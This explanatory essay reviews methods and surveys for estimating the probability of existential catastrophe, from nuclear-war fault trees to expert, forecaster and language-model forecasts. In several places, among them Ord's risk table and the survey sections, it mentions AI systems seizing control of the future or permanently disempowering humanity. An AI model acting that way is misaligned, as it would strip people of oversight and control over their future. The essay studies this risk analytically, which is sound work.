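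Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model or data. The table gives their ratings of the methods that depend more on calculation.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
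|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of events, and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low |

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review the same year. In his GCRI summary of the reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he notes that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Beard and his co-authors accept this in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but think researchers could easily do better on both counts. In their original review, they complain that many estimators, for fear of looking less credible, don't set out their reasoning or uncertainty, even though doing so takes little effort.

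Baum also insists on separating the chance of an event, such as a nuclear war, from the chance that it is severe enough to count as existential. Beard and colleagues set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, so estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe also requires the chance that the survivors never rebuild.

### Multiplying along a chain

If a disaster requires one event and then another, its probability is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second, given that the first has happened. Several scientists have used this method to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails and the infection spreads.

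The inputs are hard to estimate, even though multiplying them is easy. Beard and colleagues report that two groups of authors used this same model for the same risk and got answers more than ten million times apart. Using a simple model did not settle which laboratory records were relevant, or how much safety had improved since those records were made.

Multiplying more factors together leaves more room for error. Suppose each of four factors might be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If the true values are all at the top of their ranges, the estimate is 81 times too low. Beard and colleagues warn that combining ranges this way overstates the uncertainty, because four independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the probability on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the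 product is about nine times either way. But when one person makes all four guesses, the same optimism or pessimism may affect each of them, which would bring the range closer to 81 times either way.

Breaking a disaster into a long chain of steps can also make it look too unlikely. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about one in a thousand, but that covers only one route to the disaster. The total probability also has to include any other routes.

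Engineers use fault trees for this. They start from the final failure and work backwards through everything that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and add them when any one would be enough (which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small). Anthony Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a fault tree for an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Baum later worked with others on a larger tree that covered all the important nuclear war scenarios between all the relevant states, but they did not give an overall probability.

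Simple fault trees can badly underestimate the danger when one cause disables several safeguards. Suppose two safeguards against a mistaken launch each fail on 1% of occasions. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. Now suppose 1% of occasions fall in a severe crisis, when each safeguard fails half the time. Each still fails 1% of the time overall, because it is more reliable in calm periods. Both then fail about once in 400 occasions, 25 times as often. A Bayesian network can represent this because it gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. But someone has to supply all those probabilities. When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had yet used such a network to study existential risk directly.

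Nuclear power is one of the few fields where fault trees can be tested against experience. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares the industry's calculations with its accident record. Even the most cautious standard figure, one large release of radioactivity per 100,000 years of reactor operation, implied about 0.1 such releases in the industry's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. There had been two or four, depending on whether the damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small, so they also looked at 99 accidents of various sizes. They concluded that the calculations underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

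They attribute the discrepancy to cascades, in which one failure sets off others that the fault tree doesn't connect to it. Reactor engineers had detailed plans of the machine and thousands of reactor-years of experience, which is much more information than anyone has when drawing a fault tree for the end of civilisation.

### What near misses can tell us

A chain of probabilities for nuclear war starts with the yearly chance that one breaks out. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so analysts look at how often one nearly did. On 5 October 1960, a Greenland radar's echo off the Moon led the American early-warning system to indicate with 99.9% certainty that the United States was under nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, an operator mistakenly connected a tape of a simulated attack to the system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes both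 incidents and reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or about 144 a year.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark thinks that a global nuclear war might already have happened without Petrov and Arkhipov's refusal aboard B-59. Tegmark guesses that a nuclear war is most likely to start by accident, but says that nobody knows the probability and that estimates vary widely.

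Treating each alarm as a trial gives no tighter limit on the annual risk of war than counting the years without one. After 1,152 alarms without a war, we can conclude at the 95% confidence level that the average alarm had less than a 0.26% chance of starting one. At 144 alarms a year, that still allows an annual risk of up to 31%, the same limit that eight safe years would give if nobody had counted the alarms.

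Near misses therefore add information only if we know how near they were, which we sometimes do. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size will hit the Earth. A century of records would probably contain no impact, so counting impacts alone could make the risk look very low. Astronomers could also count the asteroids that pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre. A disc of that radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's disc, so (ignoring gravity) about one in 100 of the asteroids that cross it should hit the Earth. If 40 crossed it in a century, the estimated risk would be 0.4% a year, even if none had hit. The risk analyst Gordon Woo recommends this kind of counterfactual analysis for rare disasters generally.

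Nobody has a similar ratio for nuclear crises. To use the B-59 incident in the same way, we would need to know how likely Arkhipov was to refuse, and how likely a single nuclear torpedo was to start a general war. The safeguards caught all 1,152 false alarms, which may mean that they work, but they may also be fragile, since the last safeguard in 1962 and again in 1983 was one man's judgement.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba by treating it as the end of a sequence of four events and multiplying their probabilities. This method uses evidence from crises that stopped partway through the sequence, but the probabilities of the later events are still judgements. According to Beard and colleagues, Hellman openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist, so his estimate is hard to treat as a neutral reading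 of the record.

### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that a country uses a nuclear weapon in war. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that this escalates to a full-scale war between major nuclear powers, and a 1% chance that a full-scale war leads to an existential catastrophe. The yearly existential risk is then

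0.01 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If it stayed the same for a hundred years, the risk for the century would be about one in a thousand.

The first factor is of the same order as published estimates. The physicist David Gross says estimates made after the Cold War put the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year. In an acute crisis, the risk can be much higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes forecasts from autumn 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Six weeks later, the forecasting organisation Good Judgment put the chance at 5%.

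Samotsvety also gave a 1.6% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine in the same period. Dividing that by the first figure gives a 10% chance of escalation, as in the illustration. But a nuclear war could have spread beyond Ukraine and still been much smaller than a full-scale war, so 10% could be too high for the chain even if Samotsvety was right.

There are no data for the last factor, the chance that a full-scale war would kill everyone, perhaps through the cold and famine that followed, or leave survivors who never recovered. Someone who thinks survivors would almost certainly rebuild might put this chance at one in a thousand, while someone who doubts it might say one in ten. That disagreement alone changes the result by a factor of 100, however well we know the chance of war.

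Published estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war, which Aird (2020) compiled in a database, differ by even more. Ord's is about one in 1,000 for the next hundred years, which happens to match the illustration. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of extinction or unrecovered collapse at 0.005% for a century, a twentieth of Ord's figure. A model by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, gives a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's long-term potential *each year*, or about 25% over a century.

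Denkenberger's figure is for expected loss, which can include partial damage to the future, so it isn't strictly a probability of existential catastrophe. He took the yearly chance of war from Barrett and colleagues and multiplied it by the damage estimated in a survey. He sent the survey to 31 researchers and received seven replies, including his own. When Anders Sandberg adapted the model, the result fell to 0.051% a year.

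### David Gross's 35 years

In March 2026, Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, ended a lecture in Germany by saying that humanity's half-life was about 35 years. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* took this to mean a 50% chance that our species will be extinct in a little over three decades. But Gross based his figure on the annual risk of nuclear war, which he thought had risen from 1% to about 2%.

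In *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, Ghose interviewed Gross about the claim. Gross called 2% a crude estimate, though he thought it might be conservative. His reasons included the loss of arms control treaties, the growing number of nuclear powers, and the war in Ukraine. He did not present a model showing how these developments would double the risk.

The 35 years follow from the 2%. If the chance of nuclear war is a constant 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for t years is 0.98^t, which falls to one half after about 34 years. The continuous formula, ln 2 ÷ 0.02, gives 35. This is the median wait. The average is 50 years, because a few very long periods of peace pull it up, so an editor's note in the interview is wrong to call 35 years the average. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 50 years would be 36%, so even on Gross's figure it is an exaggeration to call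 the chance of living that long very small.

If the annual hazard stays at 2%, the median wait for a nuclear war remains 35 years however long the world has gone without one, so the figure is not a countdown to 2061. A treaty or a new arms race could also change the hazard long before then. The 81 years since 1945 are too short a record to refute the estimate, because a 2% annual hazard throughout would have left a 19% chance of avoiding nuclear war.

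To turn Gross's estimate into an estimate of existential risk, we need the other factors in the chain. The table shows how much they matter. The first two rows take "nuclear war" to mean any use of a nuclear weapon in war. The others take it to mean a full-scale war from the start.

| Nuclear war, per year | Chance of full escalation | Chance that full-scale war is existential | Existential risk over a century | Median time to existential catastrophe |
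|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 69,000 years |
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 35,000 years |
| 2% | Already full-scale | 1% | 2% | 3,500 years |
| 2% | Already full-scale | 10% | 18% | 350 years |
| 2% | Already full-scale | 100% | 87% | 35 years |

Only the last row, which assumes that every nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, gives humanity a half-life of 35 years. Even if Gross's warning about the danger of war is entirely correct, the risk of extinction could be hundreds of times lower than in that row.

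### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

One can estimate the chance of a war larger than any before it by looking at how often wars of different sizes have happened and extending the pattern, rather than by guessing how a war might escalate. This works best if the sizes follow a regular distribution. For many kinds of disaster, researchers assume a power law, in which the chance that an event is at least as large as S is proportional to 1/S^μ. The smaller the exponent μ, the more common very large events are.

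Cascades can produce such a pattern. An accident might have a one in five chance of getting ten times worse, then a one in five chance of getting ten times worse again, and so on. Accidents ten times as large would then be five times as rare, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7. Sornette and colleagues found the same exponent for losses from nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the rate of accidents fell by about 70% but the exponent didn't noticeably change, so operators had become better at preventing accidents but not at stopping them from growing.

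The extrapolated risk of the very worst events depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose that a war killing at least 3% of humanity happens once a century on average. A war that killed everyone would be about 33 times as large. We would expect 0.17 such wars a century with an exponent of 0.5, 0.03 with an exponent of 1, and only 0.0009 with an exponent of 2. The first estimate is almost 200 times the last, and the record contains too few very large wars to determine the exponent precisely.

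We also don't know whether the largest wars would follow a power law. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes fitting 111 types of distribution to data on war deaths. It warns that the far end of the true distribution may fall off faster than a curve fitted to all the data suggests. Killing the last few survivors on remote islands could be much harder than killing the same number of people in cities, and a curve fitted to past wars contains no information about that. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared two estimates for extreme magnetic storms from the Sun and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

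Extrapolation also assumes that future disasters will come from the same process as past ones. Nuclear weapons may have changed that process for war. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* raises the possibility that they prevented large conventional wars between the major powers. If so, wars before 1945 are a poor guide to how often major powers will fight and how many people will die if they do.

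The same problem affects estimates of pandemic risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths from biological warfare and terrorism follow a power law. Aird lists their estimate of the existential risk from these sources as 0.00019% a year, or about 0.02% a century. Ord's estimate of 3% for engineered pandemics is roughly 160 times higher. Much of that gap could exist because past attacks are evidence only about the biological weapons people have used, not the ones they may soon be able to make.

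### Scenarios and failure modes

Even when a danger has no smaller examples to extrapolate from, researchers can describe in detail how it might cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get probabilities from such descriptions. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimating future risks only from past events, a habit the paper calls the "Lucretius problem", covers just the first group.

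Carpenter and colleagues base their procedure on terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so that insurers can work out which buildings and employees they cover in the contaminated area. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write similarly detailed scenarios for advanced AI and a separate team of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two teams would then repeat the process so that fewer possibilities are left unimagined.

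Keeping the writers and underwriters separate seems sensible, because adding details to a story can only make it less probable but often makes it more convincing, perhaps most of all to the people who wrote it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing scenarios can also reduce excessive pessimism, because a vague fear may look less likely once someone has to spell out how it would come true. But the underwriters still need a basis for their probabilities, and they lack the kind of data that a terrorism insurer has on bombs and buildings. Their total also leaves out any scenario the writers haven't thought of.

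Failure-mode analysis does not require probabilities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace a path from a hazardous use or failure of AI to an existential outcome, but explicitly decline to estimate the probability of extinction. Along this path, the harm has to reach the real world and spread on a large scale, and attempts to stop it have to fail, as do preservation and recovery. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, because showing that an AI system could cause severe damage does not show that nobody could contain the damage or that humanity could never recover.

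GCRI reports Baum's view that quantifying a risk matters only when the result could affect what someone does. If a safeguard has no downside, a government should adopt it whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. But choices between costly safeguards, or between work on pandemics and work on nuclear war, depend heavily on the size of the risk, and identifying failure modes isn't enough to make them.

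### When the argument itself is wrong

Every calculated probability depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that the reasoning is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A scientific report normally gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. The sound case contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about 100 times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

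A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. People also make mistakes in arithmetic. Hospital staff get the dose wrong on about 1–2% of drug charts, even though patients' lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful, but they consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate. At that rate, an analysis with 20 simple calculations has about a 2% chance of containing a mistake.

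An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or because it applies a good theory through a bad model. Ord and colleagues therefore break P(A) into the probability that the theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, and the probability that the calculations are correct. This makes it easier to see where a mistake is most likely. In a nuclear chain, the multiplication is simple, and most of the doubt is about the model, which may omit a route to war or treat related events as independent.

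When an estimate of risk is moderate, a flawed argument could have overstated the risk as easily as understated it, so correcting for possible flaws usually changes the estimate little. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be far higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about the safety of particle colliders. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The figure follows from the physicists' assumptions, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the chance that those assumptions are wrong.

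A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Checking the first argument's calculations to more decimal places would reduce the chance of error far less.

The correction can matter even for the illustrative nuclear chain, whose result is far less extreme. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chain is badly wrong, perhaps because recovering from a full-scale war would be much harder than assumed, and that the yearly existential risk would then be one in 1,000. The total rises from one in 100,000 to about six in 100,000, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the chain is wrong. Studying how societies recover would therefore improve the estimate more than working out whether the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1% or 2%.

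## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

Every calculation of existential risk depends on at least one factor nobody can measure, such as the chance that the survivors of a nuclear war would never rebuild. Researchers therefore also ask well-informed people to estimate the total risk directly. Their estimates for this century range from about 1% to 50% or more, partly because they disagree and partly because different groups were asked different questions.

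### Ord's estimates, danger by danger

Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is the total of a table in *The Precipice*. When the book came out, Aird knew of no other single source of such estimates that was nearly as comprehensive (*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, 2020).

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
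|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in a million |
| Exploding star | 1 in a billion |

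"Other human-made dangers" include permanent dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhaustion of critical resources and loss of biodiversity.

The entries add up to 19%, but this double-counts futures in which two of the dangers would each have been fatal. If the dangers are independent, humanity's chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 0.98 and so on down the table, or 82.2%. That leaves a risk of 17.8%, about one in six. Removing AI would lower the total to 8.7%, about one in 11, while removing nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage instead would lower it only to 17.6%.

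Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be 47% if all were three times too low, and 6% if all were three times too high. Aird thought even this margin was surprisingly narrow. The margin seems reasonable for asteroids, which astronomers can count, but hard to justify for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Aird also found it unclear what the largest entry covers. Ord writes mainly about an AI system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse of powerful AI, but gives no separate figure for either. If the one-in-ten estimate leaves them out, the total is too low even on Ord's own view.

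The table is also not a forecast of what will happen if people carry on as they are. Ord explains in *The Precipice* that he allowed for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow, and that he would have given much higher figures for business as usual. A reader who takes one in six as a reason to relax would therefore be undermining the assumption behind it. (Ord reassessed several of the dangers in 2024.)

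Ord also gave a 50% chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future open to it. Together with the one in six, this implies that if humanity gets through the century, its chance of long-run success is 60%. Ord must therefore expect the hazard rate to fall far below its current level after 2120, because at one chance in six every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years.

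### Earlier estimates

In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation on Earth odds of "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving to the end of the century. That implies a risk about three times Ord's, but of a different event, since a war or pandemic could end the present civilisation and leave survivors who built another.

Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers, as listed by Aird, were 19% overall, 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% from the worst engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. The survey was informal. Its total is close to Ord's, although Ord was estimating a broader category over a longer period. But the participants ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI, while twelve years later Ord put nanotechnology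 in a mixed group of dangers with a combined chance of one in 50, though no events in the meantime had tested either judgement.

Other people who had thought hard about the subject gave much lower figures. MacAskill, then Ord's colleague at Oxford, put existential risk in the 21st century at 1%. In a reply to *The Precipice*, James Fodor estimated the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. These are 200 and about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figures, though Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe and did not want anyone to take his numbers very seriously. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was just as frank about his estimate that failures of alignment reduce the expected value of the future by 10%. He said he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again.

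### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out what a larger group would say after hearing the arguments on both sides, which single estimates like these can't show. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who had proven records of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

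The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, everyone could read what other teams had written and revise their forecasts again. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

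Rewarding forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100, or when the outcome would leave nobody alive to be paid. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030. For some of the longer-term questions, it also rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts, on the theory that someone who understands what well-informed people will conclude may be a more reliable forecaster.

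The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A global catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about more extreme events. The experts' forecast was about twice the superforecasters' for a global catastrophe, six times for extinction, and eight times for extinction caused by AI. For biological dangers, Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'.

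The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord about which dangers are worst. They thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while Ord thought engineered pandemics over 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war. They thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI more likely to cause extinction. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, a hundred times their figure for extinction (0.0001%). For 2100, their catastrophe figure was less than six times their extinction figure.

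The months of discussion hardly changed these results, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In line with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated how worried the others would be.

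Some participants remember more mundane obstacles. They exchanged written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Better conversations might have changed people's views more. But the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so different expectations for the next few years don't fully explain their disagreement about extinction. If they largely agree about the near future, what happens then will not easily show which of them is right about extinction.

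### What newer surveys asked

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and most large surveys since then have concentrated on AI. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. This version of the question had no end date, so we cannot convert the answers into a yearly hazard.

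People who work on preventing the catastrophe give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, all due to attend the same summit, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. A quarter said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

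The respondents did not all have the same outcome in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Some of the 25% may therefore cover futures that would not be existential catastrophes.

In May and June 2026, FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked how likely a global catastrophe would be under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was the death of a tenth of humanity, as in the tournament. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes slow progress as AI becoming a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing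 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% if progress is rapid.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In late 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical precautions, five stayed above 10%.

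These probabilities include much less severe outcomes than Ord's, so they don't show that he underestimated the risk. "Catastrophic" included any outcome with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 times as many people as the million-death threshold. FRI's median expert put the chance of AI causing a disaster that large by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

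Forecasts for several dates also contain information about the shape of the risk curve. If P₁ is the chance of the event by an earlier date and P₂ the chance by a later one, the average hazard rate between them is

ln[(1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂)] ÷ (number of years between the dates).

The table applies this to the medians from FRI's two projects. The pandemic forecasts, which Clancy reproduces, are for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

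| Event and forecasters | Yearly hazard up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters (2022) | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic, experts (2022) | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| AI catastrophe after slow progress, experts (2026) | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| AI catastrophe after rapid progress, experts (2026) | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In three of the four rows, the hazard rises after 2030 and then falls, matching the single-hump curve. In the last row, it is already near its peak before 2030. These are rough indications, because the events are global catastrophes and the median for each date can come from a different person. Still, few of the people quoted in debates about the risk curve have put numbers on its shape, and these forecasters did so even though nobody asked them about the shape.

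### Ten per cent from 241 language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the same question the AI researchers had answered, running each model five times in each setting. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the answers.

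This result adds little evidence for 10% beyond the surveys of humans. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which probably include the published surveys and the arguments over them, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Because the 241 models learned from much the same material, they are closer to one respondent than to 241, and Kauk says their answers are probably not independent judgements. Shared sources and similar fine-tuning explain their close agreement better than shared insight does.

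More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. Better models may identify more of the risks, but they may equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, and nobody has yet tested models trained without the published estimates.

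With all these groups side by side, it is clear how seldom two of them answered the same question.

| Who and when | Event and period | Answer (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation by 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
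| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| FRI's AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | 10% |

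### Who answers, and how the question is put

The 59 safety leaders' median of 25% does not represent expert opinion in general. They were attending a summit for people who already believed that existential risk deserved their attention, and people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it. The AI researchers, whose median was 5%, were chosen because they had published papers, regardless of their views on extinction. Even so, those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

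The tournament has the same problem in a milder form. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted concern about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI also had trouble recruiting experts, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, leaving those who were willing to spend dozens of hours debating existential risk.

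Selection is a reason to discount the size of a group's estimate, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. Engineers who work on bridge failures probably worry about bridges more than other people do, and they also know more about them. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years, where expecting little change is usually right. That habit could mislead them if the coming decades are unlike the past.

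Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for pandemics and nuclear war. Perhaps they had a general theory, such as a belief that governments handle new dangers badly, or perhaps they were just more pessimistic. Either way, a total like Ord's, which adds up one person's estimates for many dangers, may include the same optimism or pessimism several times.

A question's wording can matter even more than who answers it. FRI found that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so either the format or the examples could have caused the difference. People asked for a percentage may choose 1% because it seems like the smallest reasonable answer, even though a 1% chance of a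 species going extinct is very high.

An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to reasoning with probabilities. That is plausible, but a millionfold effect could be much weaker and still matter. The tournament's background reading on AI also gave the experts anchors, since it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%.

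When most people give very small probabilities, a few high answers can also greatly raise the mean. Suppose 95 out of 100 people think the risk is one in 10,000, and the other five misread the question and answer 50%. The mean is 2.5%, about 250 times what nearly everyone believes, but the median is still one in 10,000. The AI researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16%, so a newspaper can report either figure from the same answers. Careless respondents affect the median less, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, and some of them may have good reasons.

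### What the scores show so far

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback very slowly and have no obvious substitute for it. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can learn from their errors the next day. Even the final outcome would do little to show which existential risk forecasts were better. If humanity is extinct by 2100, no one will be left to check them. If humanity survives, that will favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.05 to 1, because the superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%.

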